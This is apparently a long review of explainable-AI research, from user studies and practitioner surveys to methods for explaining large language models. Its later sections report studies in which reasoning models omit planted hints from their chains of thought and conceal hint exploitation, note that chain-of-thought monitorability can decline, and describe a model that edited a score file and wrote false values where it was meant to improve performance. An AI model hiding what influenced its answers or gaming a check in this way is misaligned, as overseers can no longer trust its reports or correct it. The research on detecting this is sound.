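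Many user studies also collect opinions instead of measuring decisions. In one of those eight imaging studies, 118 people found counterfactual explanations easier to understand, more trustworthy and more satisfying than LIME or LRP. The participants were not medical experts, and their ratings do not show whether they would have caught an error.

An online survey from Stefanowski's group asked 148 people to choose the best explanations of how a neural network had recognised animals in photographs. A method that compares parts of a picture with typical examples won with 1,045 points, ahead of two others with 763 and 643. But people's choices correlated with the features they had earlier said they expected to matter, such as an elephant's trunk or a tiger's stripes. They may have chosen the explanations that matched how they recognise the animal. In that case the survey measured how plausible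 the explanations seemed, and if a network had recognised tigers by the grass around them, people would have rated an explanation that wrongly pointed to the stripes above one that correctly pointed to the grass.

The choice of comparison can also make an explanation look better than it is. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) object to the common practice of comparing a new explanation with none. They argue that almost any coherent sentence will please users, and cite a small 2019 study of a nutrition app in which empty explanations raised trust about as much as real ones. They propose using *placebic* explanations as the control, which sound like reasons but contain no information.

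They tested this with chess puzzles. Online workers practised on up to ten puzzles with an AI assistant, then tried five without its guidance. After a wrong move in practice, one group saw the recommended move alone. A second group also read an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous." A third read a useful one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." The researchers scored each puzzle with the formula

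score = 1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds)

so that faster solutions with fewer mistakes scored higher.

| Explanation | Average score in practice | Average score in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful | 0.126 | 0.129 |

In the test, people who had read useful explanations did significantly better than people who had read empty ones, but not significantly better than people who had read none. The useful explanations had therefore taught them something. The opinion survey would not have revealed this, because the three groups were about equally satisfied and readers rated the useful and empty explanations as equally informative.

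This last result also contradicts part of the argument, because Shymanski and colleagues had expected empty explanations to please people more than none. The practice scores support the warning better. The group with empty explanations significantly outperformed the group with none in practice, so a researcher who compared only those two groups would have credited the explanations with a benefit that their content could not have produced. The evidence is modest, since the researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts as incomplete, too slow or full of mistakes.

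A false explanation is a more demanding control than an empty one. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, the researchers randomly shuffled the features and their contributions, checked that the resulting explanations were medically implausible, and gave them to clinicians without saying they were wrong. If clinicians become just as confident with shuffled explanations as with correct ones, the content of the explanations cannot be what convinces them.

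### Mazes and the cost of checking

One account attributes overreliance to habits of mind: an explanation increases trust, or fixes a person's attention on the AI's answer before she has formed her own. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) instead treats overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain by getting it right. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, someone judging an AI's answer about a passage of text may need to read the passage anyway, in which case an explanation gives her no reason to stop relying on the AI.

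On this account, explanations should reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check. The researchers tested this with 731 online workers, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, close to people's 83.5% accuracy in pilot studies. The explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

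In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, highlighting the path made no clear difference. In mazes of 50 by 50, where people who saw only the AI's suggestion relied on it most, highlighting the path reduced overreliance and made people more accurate overall.

A second study gave the path as written directions, such as "left, up, right", which readers had to trace through the maze. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted path, and the written directions were no better than no explanation. In a third study, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. The group is small, but the result suggests that people seldom follow an AI they know to be wrong.

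In a fourth study, with 114 people, participants relied less on wrong suggestions when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. In the last study, the researchers measured how much money an explanation was worth to participants, who valued it more when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to follow.

### When an explanation is worth checking

The maze experiments are the clearest evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance. However, the researchers generated the explanations themselves and made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible error, an advantage that few real systems share. A path through a maze also proves that the exit is right, whereas even a faithful list of feature attributions shows only what influenced the model, not whether the model is right.

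An explanation therefore helps only if the person can recognise a fault in it with less effort than making the decision from scratch. Anyone can see a line crossing a wall. The clinicians in Michigan could diagnose pneumonia, but that expertise did not enable them to recognise a biased model from a heat map.

People also need a reason to check the AI's answers, and organisations that cannot pay for each correct decision can make checking part of the procedure. Vasconcelos and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment with *cognitive forcing*, in which people had to wait, for instance, before seeing the AI's explanation. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, and they performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. A lender that chose software based on loan officers' preferences could therefore choose the version that made them least careful. Asking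 people for an initial estimate is a milder measure, and in the apartment experiments it removed the disadvantage of showing the model's weights.

How much an explanation helps also depends on what the person already knows. A loan officer who remembers that a late payment was the bank's mistake can act on an explanation that mentions it, because she has information that the model lacks. But the same explanation will not help her notice if the lender's formula deducts too much for short employment. She would need the repayment records of many borrowers to find that out, and she has only one applicant's file.

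## What practitioners report, 2020 to 2026

Researchers have interviewed, surveyed and observed people who build and deploy AI systems to find out whether a lender's staff or customers ever see an explanation in ordinary work, and what they make of it. In an experiment, by contrast, the researcher decides who sees an explanation and what they do with it.

### Explanations for engineers

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019). Around twenty were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The other thirty or so came from companies, universities and non-profits, most of which belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice in the field.

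The data scientists without tools wanted them mainly for their own work. They hoped to learn why a model did badly on certain inputs, which inputs they could drop, and whether new data had drifted from the training data. Those in finance also had to get their models past internal risk and legal reviewers. Some wanted reasons to give to customers, and one company needed them to answer complaints.

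Organisations that already used explanations produced them mainly for engineers. Of the eight examples Bhatt and colleagues list, five served machine-learning engineers and three served professionals who worked with a model's output: loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None served the people affected by the decisions. Nobody interviewed had deployed a global explanation. Feature attribution was the most common technique, usually with Shapley values.

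One company used Shapley values to explain credit models for lenders. Before a launch, the lender's risk analysts reviewed the values to check that the model relied on the same inputs as a person would. Customer support staff could use the values to answer questions, but applicants did not see them. A US lender would still have had to send refused applicants an adverse action notice with the reasons for the decision.

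The company expressed each value as a share of the total. In the loan example, that would make high debt 39% of the refusal, short employment 33% and the late payment 28%. In all three examples meant for professionals, the test of a good explanation was completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the output. These percentages would pass that test, even though they rank the late payment last and removing the late payment would help the applicant more than longer employment would.

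The one healthcare example concerned Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. A company wanted to flag errors in people's applications and use counterfactuals to tell applicants how to correct them. To avoid impossible advice, it drew on the training data and let experts rule out certain changes. But Bhatt and colleagues again list engineers as the audience. The engineers measured how far, on average, an application had to change before the model's output changed, and used this to compare the robustness of different models.

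### Why affected people saw so little

Organisations usually judged an explanation by whether it matched what experts expected, and some had experts vet explanations before users saw them. A mismatch can mean that the model has learned something wrong or that the explanation is wrong, and an engineer can investigate which. One company that analysed videos of drivers found from heat maps that its detector of raised cheeks was relying on the mouth, because people raise their cheeks when they smile. Its engineers could act on this, but a driver shown the same heat map could not. Agreement with experts is also a weak test, because it measures whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model.

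Other obstacles were technical. An insurer wanted to show customers how it had priced similar drivers, so it tried influence functions, a technique that estimates which training cases most affected an output. The calculation was too slow to use with customers, and it mostly picked out very unusual drivers whose data influenced everyone's price. Three organisations also worried about privacy, because an explanation can reveal information about the model or the people in its training data.

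Many organisations had not decided why they wanted explanations. One research scientist said that senior managers strongly promoted explainability, and Bhatt and colleagues add that it sometimes became a box to tick. They advise organisations to identify who needs an explanation, ask those people what they need, and find out how they will use it. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) describes a follow-up day-long workshop at which academics, companies, legal scholars and policymakers tried to develop a shared vocabulary.

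The interviews do not show how common any of this was across industry. Members of the Partnership on AI probably take more interest in explanation than most companies, so other organisations may have offered affected people even less.

### Data scientists who misread the charts

If engineers are the main audience, they at least need to read the tools correctly. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether they do. The researchers asked six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built those problems into a task that used American census data to predict income. For example, they changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, the average age, as a developer might when filling in missing values. The model then treated being 38 as a sign of a high income.

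Eleven data scientists at a large technology company examined a dataset and a model, some using the curves of a generalised additive model and others using SHAP charts for a model made of decision trees. On average they noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though any expression of doubt counted as noticing. Four questioned what they saw at age 38, and one noticed that a single type of employer appeared under three names. They nevertheless rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One wrote about the jump at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it."

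Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts that swapped the names of the most and least important inputs. These people had less confidence in the model than the others but were about as willing to deploy it. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model ready for use.

When the researchers asked respondents what the score on a chart of a single prediction measured, 5.6% answered accurately and 16.4% were partly right. More than half did not understand the score at all, and the rest only repeated its label. Respondents with more machine learning experience read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model.

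Respondents read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's and with less mental effort. This result favours interpretable models, but the two tools explained different underlying models, and one of the researchers, Caruana, had developed additive models for hospitals. The survey also used prepared charts and an imaginary deployment, so respondents may have taken less care than they would at work.

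In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 11 novice and 12 expert data scientists use SHAP on records of the Titanic's passengers. The novices based their account of the data on SHAP's charts and rarely checked it by other means. The experts started from their own hypotheses and used SHAP, if at all, to confirm them. Many distrusted it because they could not work out how it calculated its numbers. Several blamed SHAP for faults in the data or the model, and only two realised that the charts had helped reveal those faults.

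The novices answered 80.9% of the questions about the model correctly, compared with 74.2% for the experts. Naqvi and colleagues attribute this to the novices studying the charts more closely. The groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance, and all the participants were 30 or younger, so the experts had short careers. Still, experience seems to have kept the experts from trusting the tool too much but led them to ignore what it could show.

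### What researchers study

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that practitioners struggle partly because researchers design new methods before deciding what the methods should achieve. They reviewed 617 papers and found that a new method was the main contribution in 77%, but only 11% included a formal definition of the goal. Just over half (56%) included a claim to have tested faithfulness, and only 11% included a study with users.

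Researchers' interests also differ from what people use. Of the papers, 18% were mainly about feature attribution, 31% about concept-based explanations, which describe a model in terms of ideas that people recognise, and 19% about mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal calculations. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom 70.6% had used feature attribution in a recent project and 11.8% had used mechanistic interpretability.

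The researchers classified the papers by having a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer twenty yes-or-no questions about each paper's claims. Its error rate in their spot checks was 12%, as large as the 11% figures, so the true shares could be noticeably higher or lower. The papers also fit the argument imperfectly. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize post hoc methods, but Gemini classed only a quarter of the papers as mainly about these and half as mainly about interpretable models.

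The review left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. When the researchers applied the same questions to 2025 papers from one conference on computer vision and one on language, just under 20% of the papers included user studies. Formal definitions were even rarer than in the main review. The exact percentages are uncertain, but both formal definitions and user studies were scarce in every field the researchers examined.

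### Useful methods that people cannot check

Moshkovitz and colleagues asked their 34 respondents about a recent project. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and these were the main results:

| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What was the explanation for? | Understanding patterns in data | 58.8% |
| | Increasing trust | 58.8% |
| | Debugging or improving the model | 52.9% |
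| | Complying with regulations | 8.8% |
| Why this method? | Easy to use or well documented | 52.9% |
| | Popular | 47.1% |
| | Backed by rigorous research | 29.4% |
| What was difficult? | Checking the explanation's quality | 44.1% |
| | Understanding the results or explaining them to end users | 44.1% |
| | Fitting the method into existing work | 38.2% |
| | Choosing the method's settings | 26.5% |
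| Did it help? | Significantly | 44.1% |
| | Moderately | 32.4% |
| | Slightly | 14.7% |
| | Not at all | 2.9% |

Each of the 34 respondents accounts for almost 3 percentage points. Twenty-four worked at universities and only six in industry, so the three respondents who mentioned regulations reveal little about how banks or hospitals use explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that people who had found the methods useful may have been more likely to take part.

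Twenty-six respondents said the methods had helped significantly or moderately, and fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, so at least seven people said both. These answers can be compatible because an explanation can be useful as a lead. Suppose the lender's developer sees unexpectedly large Shapley values for short employment, checks the records and finds that a software fault has given many applicants the wrong starting date. The explanation has helped her even if its numbers were inaccurate, because the records confirm the fault. An applicant who receives the same numbers cannot check the lender's records, so she depends on the explanation being right.

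Some of the reported benefit may also be mistaken. Eight respondents had not checked whether their explanations were faithful, and five of them assumed the explanations were faithful because they matched expectations. The data scientists Kaur and colleagues observed were confident in charts they had misunderstood. "Helped significantly" is a respondent's own judgement, and nobody measured whether the models improved.

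Nine other people had used only interpretable models, and the researchers analysed their answers separately. Seven said the models had helped significantly and two said moderately. But three did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and three found the results hard to understand or to explain to end users. With an interpretable model, no one has to check whether a separate explanation is faithful, but someone still has to explain the model to the people who need to understand it.

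Automated scoring has not solved the problem of checking explanations. For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners, three of whom had evaluated only similar texts, such as translations, rather than explanations. All nine said automated scores were becoming a popular way to judge AI-written explanations. Those in industry used them because they had no time to read thousands of texts. But one interviewee said, "The most important issue is making sense of the score." A low score can mean either that the explanation is bad or that the scoring program has made a mistake.

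Hossain and colleagues built a tool that shows the evidence behind each score. In a test with 16 people, participants found more suspicious examples with the tool than with a spreadsheet-like display, although some preferred the simpler display for looking closely at individual cases.

### A checklist for new methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose five requirements for research papers. For a method that advises refused loan applicants, they would work roughly as follows:

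1. *Define the goal.* The researchers state that the method should find the easiest realistic change that would get an applicant approved. "Making the model transparent" is too vague.
2. *Make the claim falsifiable.* They say in advance what result would show that the method does not work.
3. *Test faithfulness in a way that suits the goal.* They change each applicant's record as the method advises and run the lender's model again.
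4. *Describe a real application.* The lender could, for example, include the advice in its refusal letters.
5. *Evaluate the method in context.* They find out whether applicants who receive the letters understand the advice and can act on it.

Tests with people are expensive, so the researchers accept automated measures as a supplement, provided someone has shown that a better score correlates with better human performance on the task. Only 35.3% of their respondents used any quantitative measure.

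Practitioners also want explanations to lead to action, which requires deciding who may change what. A loan officer, for example, can correct the record of a late payment but cannot change the formula, and the developer who can change it may never hear that applicants were confused by the reasons they were given. Unless the lender gives the loan officer a way to report such problems, a fault revealed by an explanation may go uncorrected.

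Moshkovitz and colleagues do not call for a pause in developing new methods. They answer three objections to their priorities, including that many current methods are so flawed that researchers should discard them and try others instead of building theory around them. They reply that by foundations they mean clear goals and evaluations for future methods, as well as theorems about existing ones.

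Another objection is that quick, informal work helps practitioners now. The researchers reply that neglecting basic questions is short-sighted and that good theory could bring larger and more lasting advances. Those advances are a prediction, and the researchers' own survey gives the objection some support, because most respondents found imperfect methods useful.

They respond better to the claim that practice can come before theory, as it did in deep learning. Developers of deep learning could see from rising accuracy on shared tests that their methods were improving before anyone could explain why. Researchers on explanation have no comparable measure, and their faithfulness tests often contradict one another. More methods would therefore give practitioners more options without helping them decide which to use.

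The checklist is still a proposal. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite earlier work that meets each requirement individually, but concede that perhaps no single paper meets all five. They also ask reviewers to treat a good definition or evaluation as a contribution in its own right, since researchers otherwise have more to gain from publishing another method.

### Banks and their supervisors

Banks have had to justify their models to internal reviewers and supervisors since before the recent growth of AI. Bhatt and colleagues describe data scientists in finance who had to satisfy guidance that US bank regulators issued in 2011. The guidance calls for evidence that a model is conceptually sound, continued monitoring, and comparisons of its predictions with actual outcomes.

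A bank can monitor a black-box model and compare its predictions with results, but it is harder to show that the model is conceptually sound. A reviewer of the loan model could ask for evidence that justifies the extra 8-point deduction. If the lender used a neural network instead, the reviewer might not be able to tell whether it contained such a rule.

The Financial Stability Institute, which advises financial supervisors, addressed this problem in *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025). The paper says that the limited explainability of complex models causes significant difficulties for both financial institutions and regulators, particularly when institutions use the models in critical parts of their business. GRIP's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative* lists the common elements of existing guidance from several countries,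 including Britain and the United States: governance, documentation, validation, monitoring and independent review.

GRIP adds that AI tools from outside suppliers often make the problem worse. A lender that buys a credit score may be able to test how the score responds to different applicants but not see the model or its training data. It would then have to answer to its supervisor and customers for a decision rule it could not examine.

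## Explaining large language models, 2022 to 2026

A lender could replace its formula with a large language model from a supplier such as OpenAI or Anthropic. It would send in the applicant's file, ask for a decision, and receive an answer in ordinary sentences, with reasons if it asked. Chatbots made this kind of use easy from late 2022. The reasons would usually be clear and sensible, but the lender could not be sure that the decision was actually based on them.

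### Why earlier methods fit poorly

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each position it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks one of the most likely and adds it to the text, which becomes part of the input for the next token. A feature attribution explains a single number, such as a score of 44. A refusal letter of 200 tokens comes from 200 calculations, and it is unclear which of them an attribution should explain. Explaining only the word "refused" may not explain the refusal, because earlier sentences in the letter may already have made any other word unlikely.

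The loan model has three inputs, and each means the same thing in every application. A file of 1,000 tokens has no fixed set of features like these. "Late" can describe a payment or a husband who has died, and deleting "never" from "never paid late" reverses the meaning instead of removing a piece of information. An exact Shapley calculation would have to cover 2^1000 combinations of tokens. Even LIME, using 5,000 variants of the file, would have to run a very large model 5,000 times to explain one word of output.

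Suppliers of commercial models also usually do not let customers see the internal calculations that integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation need. Customers can change the text and compare the answers, but they pay for every run, and the answers may vary even when the text stays the same. Researchers have therefore looked for explanations elsewhere, in the reasoning that a model writes out and in the calculations inside it.

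### Reasoning written out in words

A *chain of thought* is text in which a language model works through a problem step by step before it answers. Writing out the steps often improves the answer, and developers now train *reasoning models* that produce a long chain of thought every time. The steps can affect the result because the model calculates each new token from the text so far. If it has written that an applicant's debts are 45% of her income, that figure can influence the next sentence. But the rest of her file can influence it too, and the chain of thought may leave out factors that affected the answer.

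Researchers test this by adding a cue to the prompt, the text given to the model, and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an early example from 2023, in which Turpin and colleagues used misleading cues, such as putting the correct answers to the sample questions in the same position or attributing an answer to an expert. These cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

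In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic inserted six types of hint into multiple-choice questions for reasoning models and examined the cases in which a hint changed the answer. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so a lack of space does not explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the acknowledgement rates only modestly before they levelled off. When training led a model to exploit hints to earn rewards, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

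Young extended the test in 2026 to 12 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. The measure was

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

An answer counted as influenced if it changed to the hinted one. This happened 10,276 times with the five hints that consisted of added text. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the variation. Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

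Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers for words related to the hint, such as "professor". These words appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, although a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, an applicant who received only the final answer would be much less likely to learn about the hint than someone who read the chain of thought.

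### One set of answers, three faithfulness rates

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young gives several possible reasons, including more explicit hints and a different way of judging the reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applies three methods of judging to the same 10,276 cases. A search for set phrases classed 74.4% of them as faithful. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases the search had missed raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 judged every case separately and classed 69.7% as faithful.

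| What the hint claimed | Influenced answers | Faithful according to the search and panel | Faithful according to Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contain this answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
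| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The methods differ most on the hint that gives a professor's opinion. A chain of thought might mention that opinion, then argue independently for the same answer. A phrase search counts this as faithful because the hint appears. Claude had the stricter task of judging whether the reasoning presented the answer as depending on the hint. The choice of method also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B came first according to the search and panel but seventh according to Claude.

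Published rates from different studies are therefore not comparable, and the higher figures of 2026 do not show that models have become more faithful since 2025. Another weakness of the test is that a model may switch to the hinted answer for an unrelated reason, in which case a chain of thought that leaves out the hint is correct.

### Ordinary questions and loan applications

Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) instead tested 15 models on pairs of ordinary questions, such as whether one place is south of another and then the reverse. Exactly one of the two answers should be yes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 attempts when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a certain salt flat in Argentina. It also answered no to the reverse question in 126 of 200 attempts.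 One of these answers was based on the argument that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents, although the model had compared their hemispheres to answer the first question.

The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was much less accurate on one version than on the other and its mistakes matched a general tendency to answer yes or no to questions of that type. By this measure, 13.49% of the 4,834 pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, but only two pairs, or 0.04%, were for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. In Anthropic's test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had mentioned only a quarter of the planted hints that influenced it, so a good result on one test does not predict a good result on another. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of a question may simply change which facts a model retrieves.

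A later experiment comes much closer to the refused applicant's situation. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had seven language models decide on 2,500 invented loan applications, as well as on job and university applications. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model reads a few applications and suggests factors that might affect the decision, such as religion or formal writing.
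2. It creates two versions of each application, one that makes the factor prominent and one that removes it.
3. The model under test decides both versions and writes out its reasoning.
4. A statistical test checks whether the decisions that differ go mostly in one direction.
5. Another language model checks whether the reasoning in those cases cites the factor. If it does so in no more than 30% of them, the researchers call the effect an *unverbalized bias*.

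Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. Where the decision changed, the model cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of cases. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation, the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one chain of thought and as outweighed by a good credit record in the other.

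The refused applicant could have checked her debts, found the figure correct and accepted the explanation. Only a comparison with the other version would have revealed the effect of religion. But the effects were small, and about a third of the detected effects had 95% confidence intervals that included zero. The method also cannot find a factor that no person or machine has suggested testing.

A chain of thought can still help people supervise a model. Researchers call reasoning *monitorable* if someone who reads it can detect misbehaviour, which may be possible even when the text omits some influences on the model's answer. For example, a model that has to plan a complicated action in writing may reveal the plan. But monitorability can decline as models change. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its newest model's reasoning had become less monitorable. An organisation that relies on reading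 the reasoning therefore has to test its monitorability again with each new model.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study what happens inside a model. At each layer, a language model represents each token by an activation vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands long. Most of these numbers respond to many unrelated things, although researchers hoped at first that each would correspond to one concept.

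The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the model represents more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept a direction, meaning a particular pattern across many numbers. For example, a vector of two numbers can represent debt, age and religion as three arrows on a flat page, 120 degrees apart. If only debt is active, at a strength of 1, the vector measures 1 along the debt arrow and −0.5 along each of the others, so ignoring negative values gives the right answer. If age is also active at a strength of 1, debt and age each measure only 0.5. Superposition therefore works well when few concepts are active at once, but the numbers in the vector do not directly show which ones are active.

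A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, simpler network that tries to recover the directions. It converts an activation vector x into a much longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from them:

f = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

The matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vectors b₁ and b₂ are parameters. In the standard version, training adjusts them to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ f(i)

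The first term penalises an inaccurate copy, and the second penalises the use of many features. Each column of W₂ has a fixed length, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the features tiny and the columns huge. With a larger λ, the network uses fewer features and they are easier to interpret, but the copy is less accurate.

The penalty also understates the strength of each feature. Suppose a vector consists only of one concept with a strength of 2, and the autoencoder has found exactly the right direction. It then minimises (2 − f)² + λf, and the solution is f = 2 − λ/2. With λ at 0.4, the feature has a strength of 1.8. Later versions use other penalties partly to avoid this problem. Training does not name the features, so a person or another language model has to look at the texts that activate a feature most and guess what it represents.

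### How a model added 36 and 59

An *attribution graph* combines such features into a diagram of how a model reached one output. Researchers replace parts of the model with a sparse approximation, calculate how much each active feature contributed to later ones, and remove the weak connections. The remaining paths lead from the tokens in the prompt to the answer. To check the diagram, researchers suppress some features in the original model and see whether the output changes as predicted.

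In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used the technique to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out from the 6 and the 9 that it must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The model had learned to write such descriptions from human texts, but had learned to do sums in a different way. Lindsey and colleagues reported that the technique gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

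### Simpler methods that did better

Sparse autoencoders produce many features with recognisable meanings, but they have done less well on practical tasks. In 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind used them to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A *linear probe*, which is a weighted sum of the model's activations with weights learned from labelled examples, did better, especially on kinds of request absent from the training data. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

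Wu and colleagues (2025) compared methods of *steering*, or pushing a model to write about a chosen concept, for instance by adding the concept's direction to its activations. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. A good way to detect a concept was to take the average activation for texts that contain it and subtract the average for texts that do not. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

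In both cases the researchers knew in advance what they were looking for. To build a probe for religion, someone must first suspect that religion matters and collect examples, whereas a sparse autoencoder might reveal a factor that nobody had considered. That is a reason to keep using sparse autoencoders for exploration, but it doesn't justify a lender treating their features as a reliable record of a decision.

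### Reading words from the middle of the calculation

A newer technique from Anthropic does not need a sparse autoencoder. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for patterns in the activations that make a model more likely to write a particular word, either immediately or later. Their *Jacobian lens* starts with an average for each layer ℓ:

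J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the activation vector at layer ℓ for the token in position t, and h(final, t′) is the vector at the last layer for the same or a later position. The derivative measures how a small change in the first vector affects the second. Averaging over positions and 1,000 prompts separates a general tendency to produce a word from effects specific to one text. Multiplying an activation vector by J(ℓ) and then applying the model's last step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list that a person can read.

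In one example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the researchers asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appears in the list partway through the calculation, although it is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. These swaps are stronger evidence than the lists alone because they show that the patterns affect the answer.

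The patterns account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. When the researchers removed the most active ones, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step problems fell almost to zero. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" made the model misidentify the language of a Spanish passage, yet it continued the passage in Spanish. The lens therefore misses much of the calculation.

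The lens can reveal things that a model's text leaves out. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead, and "manipulation" appeared in the list while the model wrote the false values. A lender's developer might similarly find "religion" in the list for an application when the model's refusal mentioned only debt. This would be a good lead, but the developer would still have to change the pattern or the application to find out whether religion had affected the decision.

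Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens covers only concepts with a single-token name and sometimes produces lists that make no sense. They also acknowledge that it does not show how the words relate to one another. A list with "late", "payment" and "bank", for example, would not show whether the applicant or the bank was at fault. They do not claim that the lens is enough to monitor a model for misbehaviour, since a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass these patterns. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, although Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on another model.

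### Mechanisms and reasons

Describing how a model reached an answer is different from giving a reason to believe it, as the sum of 36 and 59 shows. The model did not reach 95 by carrying the 1, but that method is a good reason to believe that 95 is correct, and anyone can check it. The attribution graph describes the model's calculation better, but a rough estimate and a last digit would not be a convincing justification for the answer.

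A refused loan applicant is in a different position, because the lender, rather than a rule of arithmetic, sets the standard for approval. A sensible reason is no use to her if the lender did not apply it. She needs to know which facts about her counted, whether they are correct and what she could change. She cannot learn this from a diagram of features until someone translates it into facts about her and compares them with the lender's policy. Even with the loan model, whose mechanism is completely known, the lender still has to decide whether to report the late payment as 6 points or 14.

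Human explanations can be unfaithful too. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, with colleagues, point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that people often invent explanations of their own mental processes. A loan officer may sincerely attribute a rejection to the applicant's debts when something else influenced the decision. This is a fair objection to holding language models to a higher standard than people, but a lender can test a model by rerunning it on thousands of altered applications, which it cannot do with a loan officer.

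Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize explanation methods that are meant to help users. They exempt work on model internals that mainly aims at scientific understanding. By that standard, attribution graphs and the Jacobian lens are promising science, but a company that offered them to customers as explanations would have to show that they help.

### What an applicant, a lender and a regulator can use

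The applicant can use a chain of thought as a list of things to check. If it mentions a late payment that was the bank's mistake, she can dispute the record. But she cannot tell what it leaves out. She would learn more if the lender deleted the late payment from her file, ran the model several times and told her how often the decision changed.

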